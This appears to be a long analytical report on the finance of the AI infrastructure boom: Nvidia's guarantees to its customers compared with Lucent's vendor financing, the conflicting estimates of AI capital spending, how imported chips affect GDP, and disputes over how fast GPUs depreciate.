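Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, defended the company's use of cash on the earnings call of 17 November. She said that its suppliers "are working feverishly to build more" and may need capital, and called helping them a great use of Nvidia's money. That is a fair defence of investments in suppliers, because the money helps Nvidia get parts and does not come back as sales.

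Kress said that Nvidia helps only some customers to finance data centres, and studies a company's strength and plans before it does. She also said that returning money to shareholders was a "super top priority". Nvidia spent $61.2 billion on its own shares in the nine months, slightly more than it spent on other firms' shares, so supporting customers has not stopped it from returning large sums to shareholders.

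Choosing investments carefully protects Nvidia from backing a badly run neocloud, but protects it much less from a fall in demand for AI, which would hurt even well-run neoclouds and labs at the same time. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia would then be "double exposed", since its chip sales would fall along with the value of its stakes.

If Nvidia's sales ran a quarter below their October pace for a year, it would lose about $116 billion of revenue and, at a 75% margin, $87 billion of gross profit. If its shares in other companies, worth about $99 billion in July, also lost half their value, it would lose about $50 billion more. That would increase the loss by more than half, before counting any guarantees. Nvidia is profitable enough to survive both losses, but its shareholders would lose much more than those of a chipmaker that had only sold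 chips. Its holdings in other companies can also fall in value during a boom. Nvidia lost about $1 billion on its private holdings that quarter, although gains on other shares more than made up for it.

Kisner did not think Nvidia was foolish to invest. It has the cash, and the stock market has rewarded it for supporting the AI boom. But Kisner also said that a cynic could accuse Nvidia of "just generating their own demand". Nothing Kress said on the call settles whether that is true, because the strong customers Nvidia chose might still have bought fewer chips without its help.

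### Lucent, Nortel and the telecom boom

During the telecom boom of the late 1990s, equipment makers lent large sums to the new telephone and internet companies that were buying their equipment to build networks across the United States. By 2000 Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, more than a quarter of its annual sales. Nortel, its Canadian rival, had promised around $3 billion, about a tenth of its annual sales.

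Winstar, which offered businesses telephone and internet service by radio, was one of Lucent's borrowers. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, and Winstar used the loans to build its network with Lucent's help. In April 2001 Lucent refused to advance about $90 million more, and Winstar went bankrupt owing it roughly $700 million. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Lucent of improperly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in its fiscal year 2000, including a software sale to Winstar.

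Once investors stopped funding the new carriers, many failed within two years. Lucent set aside roughly $3.5 billion for customers' bad debts and loans in 2001 and 2002. Over the same period its yearly sales fell from about $29 billion to $12 billion, so the lost sales did far more damage than the bad loans. Loans to customers were a small part of Nortel's troubles. It lost more than $27 billion in 2001, mostly because it wrote down companies it had bought at high prices, and it went bankrupt in 2009.

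| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support promised | about $8 billion of loans and guarantees | $118 billion of guarantees and $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds |
| Share of a year's sales | more than a quarter | about a third, at the October pace |
| Seller's finances | had to arrange $6.5 billion of bank credit in early 2001 | earned $65.3 billion in one quarter |
| What the customers built | networks with far more capacity than they could use | data centres that are in short supply |

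The two cases are alike in how large the promises are relative to sales and in how losses would occur. The equipment makers' customers were in the same business and relied on the same investors, so they failed together, just as orders for equipment were collapsing.

Lucent was short of cash and lent money it could not afford to lose, whereas Nvidia could pay out its entire $118 billion of guarantees from about two quarters of profit at the current rate.

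Nvidia has stronger customers than Lucent did, but this difference is less reassuring than it seems. Lucent also sold most of its equipment to large, established telephone companies, and these cut their orders too when the boom ended. The hyperscalers could do the same if they found that they had built too much.

The other difference is how heavily customers use what they buy. Telecom firms laid fibre for traffic they expected later, partly because of a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was doubling about once a year, and much of the fibre lay unused when the carriers failed. AI firms already use the chips they have, and rental prices for chips that are several years old have held up, so a sudden discovery of empty data centres is less likely today. But many of the largest campuses, including the one in Ohio, open in 2028 or later, and today's prices are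 weak evidence of demand then.

### What the central banks conclude

The IMF's concern has grown during 2026. In April it said that some AI firms were relying more on circular financing, but that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October it listed three risks that could sharply tighten financial conditions: government bond yields, cyberattacks, and a correction in AI shares and debt. It expected circular deals to make such a correction worse.

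The Fund's reason is close to Kisner's. Banks call an exposure "wrong-way risk" when it grows as the other party becomes less able to pay. According to Stan, the IMF applied the term to circular deals because the stakes lose value "precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired". Jason Wu, one of the two officials who reported the review, used the phrase "triple whammy" for what would happen if a funded lab got into trouble. Its suppliers would have to lower their sales forecasts and write down their shares in it, and the debt in the deals would also lose value.

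The Federal Reserve thinks the guarantees and shareholdings could leave the biggest technology companies bearing part of the losses if AI slumped. That would hurt their shareholders but protect some lenders, who could collect from a firm as rich as Nvidia or Alphabet if a neocloud failed.

Only a small part of the Fed's $3 trillion total is support for customers. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from the seven firms' filings and reached $3.18 trillion. Guarantees made up $115 billion of that, or about 4%, and the rest was the firms' own leases and orders. Adding the Ohio guarantee, which Nvidia signed after the date of the Fed's figures, raises the share to about 7%. That includes Meta's $28 billion guarantee for Hyperion, which isn't support for a customer because Meta will use the campus itself. Without it, the share is about 6%.

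In a survey of the New York Fed's market contacts, 87% named AI as a threat. A broad fall in risky assets came second at 52%, according to Lichtenberg. The survey is weaker evidence of worry about circular deals than it seems, because the contacts had several reasons for naming AI. 樊 lists high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks as well as complex financing, so the share who worry about circular deals in particular must be lower, perhaps much lower.

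The Bank for International Settlements is more concerned that firms often disclose the terms of these deals poorly and that borrowers might pledge the same asset several times, according to Quartz (2026). Suppose a neocloud owns chips worth $3 billion and pledges them to two lenders, each of which lends $2 billion. Each loan looks safe to a lender that doesn't know about the other, but if the neocloud fails, the two lenders have claims of $4 billion on chips worth at most $3 billion.

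Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limits on borrowing in the AI sector, including rules that make banks hold more capital against loans to AI firms and keep banks from lending too much to a few firms. Such rules would reduce the banks' losses but do little about the private funds and insurers that hold much of the riskiest debt. They also would not stop a chipmaker from investing its own profits in its customers.

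## Why AI investment is hard to measure

There is no agreed figure for total AI investment, which makes it hard to say how much of it depends on circular deals. Published totals for 2026 range from about $600 billion to more than $800 billion. The firms have since spent more than the lowest forecasts, but even figures published within two months of each other differ by more than $100 billion.

"AI investment in 2026" could mean the cash that the largest firms pay for property and equipment during the year, or the value of everything they take delivery of, however they pay for it. Either figure could include only the part that serves AI, and could cover the world or just the United States. Some people also use the phrase for contracts that firms sign in 2026, even if no money changes hands until 2030.

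### What the published totals include

In November 2025, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) forecast that the five largest hyperscalers would spend $602 billion in 2026. By May, *Who is paying for AI?* (Bahure, 2026) put the five firms' reported capex at $646 billion and added about $140 billion for projects that they finance outside their own accounts. The highest figure, in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* by the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), is based on US government statistics, which cover every business in the country but leave out data centres abroad.

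| $ billion | Whose spending | Period | What the figure includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 602 | Five hyperscalers | 2026 | Forecast of capex, made in November 2025 | Chalfin and Pugh |
| 646 | Five hyperscalers | 2026 | Reported capex | Bahure |
| over 690 | Five hyperscalers | Fiscal 2026 | Cash capex only | FactSet |
| 720–740 | The same firms without Oracle | Calendar 2026 | The firms' own guidance, on differing definitions | Fitzgerald |
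| 786 | Five hyperscalers and outside vehicles | 2026 | Reported capex plus projects off the balance sheet | Bahure |
| nearly 800 | Five hyperscalers | Calendar 2026 | Guidance, with finance leases and customer prepayments | FactSet |
| 840 | All businesses, in the US only | Yearly rate, late 2026 | Data centres and all computers and communications equipment | Furman |

FactSet published both of its figures in the same article. They cover the same five firms and differ by about $100 billion.

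FactSet's higher figure and Bahure's differ by only $14 billion, but they don't confirm each other because they include different items. FactSet added finance leases and customer prepayments, presumably equipment that customers pay for in advance. Bahure added joint ventures and private loans. If these additions don't overlap, a total that included all of them would exceed $900 billion.

Analysts don't agree about past years either. For 2025, the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) gives $412 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, while Chalfin and Pugh expected $443 billion for their five firms. For 2024, Chalfin and Pugh gave $256 billion. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy, gives only $245 billion for that year, even though its longer list of firms also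 includes Tesla, IBM and CoreWeave. The Bank of Italy economists used fiscal years, and finance leases may explain some of the remaining difference.

### Finance leases

Firms treat finance leases in at least three ways in their guidance. Suppose a firm takes $10 billion of servers on a five-year finance lease at the end of 2026 and repays $2 billion of the lease debt each year.

| $ billion | 2026 | Each year, 2027–2031 | Total |
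|---|---|---|---|
| Capex with new finance leases, as Microsoft reports it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cash capex plus lease repayments, as in Meta's guidance | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Cash capex only, as in Amazon's guidance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A total of the firms' guidance mixes all three. It can also change even if no firm changes its plans, as when Microsoft's forecast fell in July after the change in how it accounts for leases. FactSet had published its total of nearly $800 billion six days earlier, so it presumably used the older, higher forecast.

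Growth rates have the same problem. Between July and September 2026, Microsoft's capex, including finance leases, rose 30% to $45.2 billion. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), its cash payments for property and equipment rose faster because goods are not paid for when they arrive and because finance leases made up a smaller share of total capex.

Even cash capex takes some care to measure. Epoch AI took "purchases of property and equipment" from four firms' filings but had to use an item with a different label for Amazon.

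### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's capital spending pays for warehouses and delivery as well as data centres. Of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026, $51.1 billion, or 65%, was for Amazon Web Services, by Fitzgerald's count. Amazon's total rose 44% from the previous quarter, but the AWS part rose only 18%. On those figures, about two-thirds of the $24 billion increase came from outside the cloud business, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to AI.

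About 21% of Amazon's investment was outside AWS in the second quarter, and 35% in the third. At those shares, between $46 billion and $77 billion of the investment Amazon forecasts for the whole year would be outside AWS. The $31 billion difference is large enough to matter in a four-firm total of $730 billion.

Amazon's balance sheet doesn't show how much it has invested in AI. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) found in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property at the end of 2025, measured before depreciation. The other two-thirds includes both warehouses and data centre buildings.

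### Fiscal years

Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ran from July 2025 to June 2026, and Oracle's from June 2025 to May 2026. When spending grows quickly, a fiscal year that starts earlier has a much smaller total.

Microsoft's spending for 2026 is roughly $25 billion higher if measured by calendar year than by its fiscal year, which ended in June. The company spent $41 billion in April to June 2026 and $45.2 billion in July to September. It expects to spend more than $50 billion in October to December and about $170 billion in calendar 2026, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*. That leaves at most about $34 billion for January to March. Spending in July to September was 30% higher than a year earlier, which implies about $35 billion for the same quarter of 2025. If spending in October to December 2025 was similar, the fiscal 2026 total was around $145 billion.

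Oracle's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. For example, Oracle's spending from June to August counts as July to September. This is reasonable for a chart of long-term trends, but it means that Oracle's total for a single year includes spending from the previous December and leaves out spending from that year's December.

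### Which spending is for AI

None of these adjustments separates AI from everything else that data centres do. The hyperscalers don't divide their cloud revenue or profit between AI and ordinary services such as web hosting and databases, and Carpinelli and colleagues think the ordinary services still bring in most of the revenue.

Firms describe their capital spending in vague terms. In 2025 Alphabet said that a majority of its planned $75 billion in capital spending would go on technical infrastructure. That could mean anything from $38 billion to $74 billion, and the same infrastructure also runs Google's search engine.

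Chalfin and Pugh estimated that AI would account for about 75% of the five firms' capex in 2026, or $450 billion. A common method for such estimates, which Soto and colleagues describe, is to extend the spending trend from before 2023 and count everything above it as AI, so the result depends on the trend chosen. Chalfin and Pugh's growth rates imply that the five firms spent about $157 billion in 2023. The table splits Chalfin and Pugh's $602 billion forecast for 2026 into AI and ordinary spending, under three assumptions about how ordinary spending has changed since 2023.

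| Yearly growth in ordinary spending since 2023 | Ordinary spending, 2026 | AI spending, 2026 | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $157 billion | $445 billion | 74% |
| 10% | $209 billion | $393 billion | 65% |
| 20% | $271 billion | $331 billion | 55% |

The 75% estimate is therefore close to assuming that ordinary spending hasn't grown since 2023. However, the 2023 figure already included some AI spending. If 55% to 75% of the current guidance of $720–740 billion is for AI, the four largest firms will spend about $400 billion to $555 billion on it. The true share may well be higher, because total spending has risen well above what Chalfin and Pugh forecast.

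Some spending is hard to classify even in principle. Andy Jassy told investors that when customers invest in AI, they also use more of Amazon's ordinary computing, storage and networking. That extra capacity belongs in an estimate of how much spending would disappear in an AI slump, but not in an estimate of what it costs to run AI models.

### Rented capacity

Rent under an operating lease or a cloud contract doesn't count as capex. According to FactSet, the five hyperscalers have about $820 billion in lease commitments that are not yet on their balance sheets. Soto and colleagues warn that, as the firms lease more, their capex could increasingly understate AI investment.

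Whether rent should be added to a total of AI investment depends on who bought the servers, because the total may already include them. If Microsoft rents servers from a neocloud, a total of the five hyperscalers' capital spending leaves them out. If Meta rents servers from Google Cloud, Google's capital spending already includes them, so adding Meta's rent would count them twice.

Bahure offers $140 billion as an estimate to fill the gap, but the figure has two weaknesses. First, a vehicle can borrow in one year and build over several. Meta's Louisiana joint venture, for example, raised the money for a campus that opens in 2029. Second, Bahure notes that neoclouds account for much of the sector's private credit, so part of the sum may belong to firms outside the five.

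### Private firms and promises

CoreWeave listed its shares in early 2025 and published its 2024 figures in its first report as a public company. The Federal Reserve economists' capex chart therefore includes CoreWeave's purchases only from 2024 onwards. Crux AI and Nscale are still private, so a series built from US company filings omits their purchases. If one of them listed, the series would rise even if that company had bought nothing new.

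OpenAI leaves a much larger gap in the data. It rents most of its computing and publishes no accounts, so people often use its announced commitments instead. Bahure counts about $1.15 trillion of commitments to suppliers over the next decade, including $350 billion to Broadcom. The total averages about $115 billion a year. Sam Altman's earlier figure of $1.4 trillion averages $175 billion a year, and the company's later plan about $120 billion. None of these figures measures OpenAI's investment in 2026, and much of the money will be rent for machines that other firms count in their capex.

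Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments can mislead in the same way. The part spent on TPU systems that Alphabet will sell will never appear as capex. The rest will become capex or running costs as the goods arrive, so adding commitments to capex in successive years counts many of the same chips twice.

### One purchase, $65 billion of headlines

Labs rent from hyperscalers, and hyperscalers rent some of their capacity from neoclouds, so one set of chips can pass through four companies' announcements.

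Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of accelerators and rents them to a hyperscaler for five years at $4 billion a year, the same ratio of rent to equipment cost as in the earlier 100-megawatt contract. The hyperscaler uses them to serve a lab, which commits to pay $5 billion a year.

| Headline | $ billion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker's sales | 10 | The purchase, as the seller records it |
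| The neocloud's capex | 10 | The same purchase, as the buyer records it |
| The hyperscaler's lease obligation | 20 | Five years' rent for the same chips |
| The lab's compute commitment | 25 | The same rent plus the hyperscaler's costs and profit |
| Total | 65 | One purchase of $10 billion |

Even if the hyperscaler and the lab paid just enough to cover the price of the chips, the headline figures would add up to $40 billion. The $15 billion that the lab pays on top of that price is additional spending, but most of it goes on electricity, staff, interest and profits over five years, and only the part that pays for the building is investment.

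The neocloud will also report a backlog of $20 billion and the hyperscaler one of $25 billion, so carelessly adding up every firm's figures would give $110 billion. Including the neocloud's loan would add several billion more. If the hyperscaler's contract counts as a finance lease, its own capex may rise by roughly the value of the chips, so even a total that counts only capex could include the chips twice.

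Several companies' figures could include the same TPUs that Crux AI is buying from Google. Alphabet's backlog already includes the $16.8 billion contract, and its purchase commitments presumably include some of the parts. Crux will record capex when the machines arrive. If Meta signs its lease, it will report a commitment that may run to tens of billions of dollars for many of the same TPUs.

### Data centres in the national accounts

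Government statisticians avoid most of this by counting an asset once, when a business acquires it to use for more than a year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP, sorts business investment into structures, equipment and intellectual property (Klein, 2025, *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*). AI has no category of its own, so economists look for AI investment within broader categories.

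| What a firm pays for | Where it appears | What else is in the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre buildings and cooling | Structures, from Census Bureau construction data | Ordinary data centres |
| Servers and accelerators | Equipment: computers and peripherals | Office computers |
| Networking | Equipment: communications | Mobile phone and broadcasting equipment |
| Software | Intellectual property | Mostly software unrelated to AI |
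| Training a new model | Intellectual property: research and development | All other research |
| Power plants and lines | Structures: power | Supply for factories and homes |

In the example, GDP includes the neocloud's $10 billion as investment. It doesn't separately count the rent the hyperscaler pays, which is an intermediate cost, meaning a payment for something that goes into another product. How the lab's spending enters GDP depends on what the lab does with the computing. Training a model is investment in research, even on rented machines. A subscription that a person buys is consumption, but one that a company buys for its staff enters GDP only through what the company sells.

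Estimates of how much AI investment adds to GDP depend on which kinds of spending are counted. Klein found that above-trend spending on data centre buildings, computers and communications equipment made GDP 0.2% to 0.3% larger in the second quarter of 2025. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, also counted power construction, software and research, and got about 0.5% for the same quarter.

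Klein argued that the BEA's methods probably don't capture all the equipment the five hyperscalers buy, and that GDP would be about 0.4% higher if they did. An omission matters most if customs officials record a server as an import but the BEA doesn't record it as investment, because its full value then lowers measured GDP.

### Why imported chips cancel out

GDP is the value of what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it from spending:

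GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a US firm spends $40 billion on a data centre, $30 billion of it on servers from abroad and $10 billion on American construction. Investment rises by $40 billion and imports rise by $30 billion, so GDP rises by $10 billion. Imports are subtracted only because the investment figure includes foreign production, so they don't make the economy smaller.

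The US imports most of its servers, many of them from Mexico and Vietnam, even when an American company designed the chips. In the last quarter of 2025, spending on AI-related categories added about 0.75 percentage points to the annual rate of US growth before subtracting imports, but only 0.14 points after, according to Soto and colleagues' estimates, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the next quarter, the contribution after imports rose to 0.73 points, although spending on AI had not grown fivefold. The contribution rose because spending was stronger and because net imports of computers subtracted 0.45 points, down from 0.61 the quarter before.

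Subtracting the full price of imported chips may make GDP understate what the United States earns from the AI boom. Take a GPU that sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25 to make in Taiwan. If a US buyer imports it at $100, investment and imports both rise by $100 and GDP doesn't change, though $75 went to an American company for design, software and profit. The national accounts should record that $75 as an export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that they may not fully do so.

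### Furman's estimate of 0.3%

Furman's estimate of how much data centres have raised GDP has four steps:

1. In late 2026 US businesses were spending about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, on data centres, computers and communications equipment.
2. Some of that would have happened without AI. Compared with the trend from 2015 to 2022, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter, or about $440 billion a year.
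3. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports: about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP, or $110 billion a year, for American producers.
4. Furman then put the extra spending into FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy. In the model, people who earn money from the boom spend some of it, while the Fed raises interest rates and other investment, such as housing, suffers.

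As a result, GDP was about 0.3% higher in the third quarter than it would have been otherwise, and unemployment was about 0.1 percentage points lower. The increase in GDP is almost the same as the domestic spending in step 3, so the effects of the extra demand and the higher interest rates seem roughly to offset each other.

The result depends heavily on the import share. If imports took 90% of the extra spending, the domestic part would be 0.13% of GDP; if they took half, it would be 0.65%. Furman thinks the true share could be above 75%, which would make the effect smaller. However, the model, FRB/US, could make the 0.3% too low. Furman says in *What If?* that it tends to show small responses to changes, partly because its limitations can understate them.

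The 0.3% also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, and the extra spending by people whose AI shares have risen in value. Including that spending raises the estimate to 0.6%.

A year earlier, a calculation by Furman gave a very different impression. He found that information-processing equipment and software, only 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The two numbers don't conflict, because the 92% is a share of growth in a slow half-year, includes software and doesn't subtract imports. Furman also said that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have produced some growth elsewhere. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports, technology investment accounted for about 20% of growth in the first nine months of 2025.

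Furman's 1.3% in step 2 and the Federal Reserve's figure for 2025 are similar in size but measure different things. Furman's figure covers investment above a trend by all businesses in the United States. The Federal Reserve's figure, $412 billion or 1.31% of US GDP, covers all capital expenditure by five firms worldwide, but Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that only about half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States.

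### What a sound count would need

The best way to measure AI investment is to count spending by the first owner of each building or machine, on the day of delivery. In the example, that gives $10 billion, whatever the companies further along the chain promise each other. This method would include neoclouds, developers and joint ventures, and exclude rents, backlogs, loans and guarantees.

Measuring investment by chipmakers' sales instead would be easier, because only a few firms sell accelerators and the largest publish their sales every quarter. But it would leave out the buildings, and Google doesn't publish a price for the TPUs it makes for itself. Chip sales are more useful as a check on the owners' figures. If owners reported buying many more accelerators than the chipmakers had sold, their combined total would include some chips twice.

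The count would also need a single definition of AI investment. The simplest covers accelerators, the servers and networks that connect them, and a share of the building and power supply proportional to the electricity this equipment uses. A wider definition would add the ordinary servers that AI customers rent. Either would work if everyone used it for the same calendar year and territory.

Firms don't publish enough detail for AI investment to be measured accurately. Alphabet says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking, and Microsoft says that about three-quarters of its capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Neither figure separates AI from other spending, because ordinary servers and processors fall into the same categories. An accurate count would need each owner's spending on accelerators and a schedule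 showing which year's payments each commitment covers. Tenants would also have to say whether their landlords' machines are new, since a lease on an old data centre involves no new investment. Private companies such as OpenAI and Crux AI would have to publish the same figures, which they are not currently required to do.

Statisticians could publish figures on AI as a satellite account, a set of statistics separate from GDP that covers one activity across many industries. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) built a first version, which they call "AI GDP", in *Measuring the AI economy*. They estimate that it grew by more than 2,500% in both 2024 and 2025, after adjusting for quality. Spending can't have grown that fast. The figure reflects how much better and cheaper the models became, so it doesn't measure how much anyone invested.

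## Depreciation and the return on a data centre

Investment in AI equipment pays off only if the equipment earns back its cost before it fails or falls too far behind newer machines. Nobody knows in advance how long that will take, but each firm has to choose how many years to spread the cost over in its accounts, and its choice changes the profit it reports now.

Alphabet spent about $33 billion on servers and networking in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% of its capex. It depreciates this equipment over six years, so the purchases will add about $5.6 billion a year to its costs. Over four years, they would add $8.3 billion a year, so profit would be about $2.8 billion lower in each of the first four years and $5.6 billion higher in the fifth and sixth. The total cost is $33 billion either way. The choice doesn't affect Alphabet's cash, because it has already paid for the servers,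 or its tax bill, because US tax law sets separate depreciation schedules.

The $2.8 billion gap is small compared with Alphabet's operating profit, which is running at about $160 billion a year. But Alphabet buys more servers every quarter, and four quarters of similar purchases would widen the gap to about $11 billion a year, or 7% of that profit.

### The lives each firm uses

| Firm | Useful life of most servers | Latest change |
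|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | six years | lengthened from four in 2023 |
| Microsoft | six years | lengthened from four in 2022 |
| Oracle | six years | lengthened from five in fiscal 2025 |
| Meta | five and a half years | lengthened from five in January 2025 |
| Amazon | five years for some, six for others | shortened for some in January 2025 |

Meta raised its estimate of its servers' useful life from four years to four and a half in the second quarter of 2022, and to five two quarters later, according to The Stack. A later increase cut its depreciation by $2.29 billion and raised its net income by $1.96 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to a Hudson Labs table of filings. Meta has since extended the estimate to seven years for some of its non-AI servers, Calcalist reports.

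Amazon, by contrast, took a $920 million charge in late 2024 for retiring some equipment early, then cut the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five. *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes its reason, the "increased pace of technology development", especially in AI. The shorter useful life lowered Amazon's net income by $677 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026).

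The newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet found it odd that adding six months to server lives saved Meta $2.9 billion in a year, while cutting twelve months cost the much larger Amazon only about $1 billion. This is partly because Amazon changed only some of its servers, and partly because a new life applies only to the cost a firm hasn't yet charged. A $100,000 server with a five-year life has $20,000 left to charge after four years. If the firm then extends the life to five and a half years, it spreads that $20,000 over eighteen months instead of twelve. The annual charge falls by a third, to about $13,300, although the life has grown by only a tenth. A firm with many older servers therefore gains a lot from a small extension.

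### Michael Burry's estimate

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, estimated in November 2025 that the largest technology firms would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He called stretching useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" (quoted in Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). He argues that Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and each one makes older chips less valuable.

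Burry's figure of $176 billion is plausible if the chips last four years or less, so the dispute is about whether they will. The four largest firms plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026. If 60% of that goes on computing equipment, the equipment will cost about $440 billion. Depreciation on it would be $73 billion a year over six years or $110 billion a year over four, a gap of $37 billion a year. Adding the 2027 and 2028 purchases could easily bring the total gap above $176 billion.

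Other critics have argued that the chips won't last six years. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Chris Brightman treats equipment as finished once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running cost and cost of capital. That is a sensible test for deciding whether to buy a chip, but not whether to keep using it. An owner who has already paid for the chip should run it for as long as the rent exceeds the running costs.

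*AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a data centre with a fixed power supply can gain by replacing old chips that still make money, because new ones do far more work with the same electricity. It also argues that there are probably too few buyers for the used chips.

### The replies

The owners' simplest reply is that the chips don't break. Zeoli (2026) collected failure records in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* A university computing centre with 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips and 608 of the newer H100s replaced six cards, an annual rate of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The often-quoted 9% annual failure rate comes from Meta's count of interruptions while it trained a model, most of which a restart fixes. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after that chip came out.

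Working is not the same as earning, so the owners add that old chips move to lighter work. A lab trains its newest model on the newest chips and uses older ones to run finished models, adapt small ones or process jobs that can wait. Barkr describes the A100 going through these stages, from training in 2021 and 2022 to overnight batches now. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software also keeps old hardware productive, according to Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*

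Auditors also check whether the estimates are reasonable, but the range of reasonable estimates is wide. EY audits Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and has accepted useful lives of six years at Alphabet, five at Amazon and five and a half at Meta.

Accounting rules also require firms to write down servers that lose value, but the test is loose. As Rajgopal explains, a US firm must write equipment down when the undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment falls below book value (cost minus depreciation so far). Suppose a server has a book value of $20,000 and will bring in $7,000 a year for three more years. The total is $21,000, so the firm writes nothing down, though a buyer who wanted a 10% return would pay only about $17,400. Firms usually apply the test to groups of assets, so high earnings from some servers can also prevent a write-down of others.

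### What old chips rent and sell for

Economists measure an asset's depreciation by how fast its rental value falls with age, a definition that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) takes from earlier work. Zeoli's figures can be used to measure this for the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8 | spot |
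| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | spot |

Burry published his estimate within weeks of the low. The recovery was a surprise because the newer Blackwell chips were arriving in large numbers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the recovery to demand from AI agents and image and video models, and to a memory shortage that delayed new servers. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

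The A100 is older, so it has a longer price record. Amazon rented it out for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 it rented for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, so it still earns roughly three times what it costs to run. In August CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029. On Zeoli's costs, the Princeton note was already wrong when it claimed that rents for both chips, at $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, were down to running costs plus a small margin.

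Resale prices are harder to interpret because valuations differ widely. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper about building a working cluster from second-hand chips, priced a used H100 at about $18,500 in March 2026. A new one cost about $32,000 in 2024. If a chip bought in March 2024 were written off evenly, it would be worth $18,500 after two years if its life were about 4.7 years. That is shorter than Alphabet assumes and longer than Burry does. Barkr, which sells chip valuations to lenders, values the same chip at $25,000 to $30,000, which implies a life of nine years or more.

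The two disagree even more about the price of an A100. Barkr puts it at $10,000 to $15,000. Cao and colleagues found the version with less memory at $1,900, down 84% from its launch price, though they use $5,800 for an A100 elsewhere in the paper. Even $1,900 is more than the roughly $330 that a six-year depreciation schedule would leave on a chip bought at launch.

Few owners will sell their chips at these prices. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *The Second Contract* that racks rarely move once installed, and that some loan agreements forbid their sale. For most chips, the price that matters is the rent in the second contract, after the first customer's term ends.

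That price may have started to fall. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips. Parekh reported that Anthropic was handing back rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per hour. Brokers also told The Information that some AI start-ups had more servers than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). A few weeks of falling prices have not reversed a year of increases, but they show how much a shortage had raised rents in early 2026.

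Rents may fall further if labs have to charge their own customers less. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text that models process, fell sharply. A chip's earnings depend on how many tokens it produces and the price of each. If token prices halve in a year and better software lets an old chip produce 30% more tokens, its earnings fall by 35%. New chips make up more of the loss because their hardware is also faster.

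So far, the evidence favours the firms over Burry for chips bought up to about 2023. It is much less informative about the chips they are buying now. Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was nearly as large as the $115 billion a year that the Princeton note used to cast doubt on buyers' ability to absorb the old chips. The chips bought in 2026 will reach their fifth year in 2030 or 2031, in far greater numbers than the A100s did.

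### Charging the cost too evenly

Zeoli thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. An H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would have earned about $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it earns $12,000 in each of the next three years, the six-year total is about $101,000, half of it from the first two years. Straight-line depreciation is $6,667 a year, so reported profit falls from $25,800 in the first year to $5,300 in the last.

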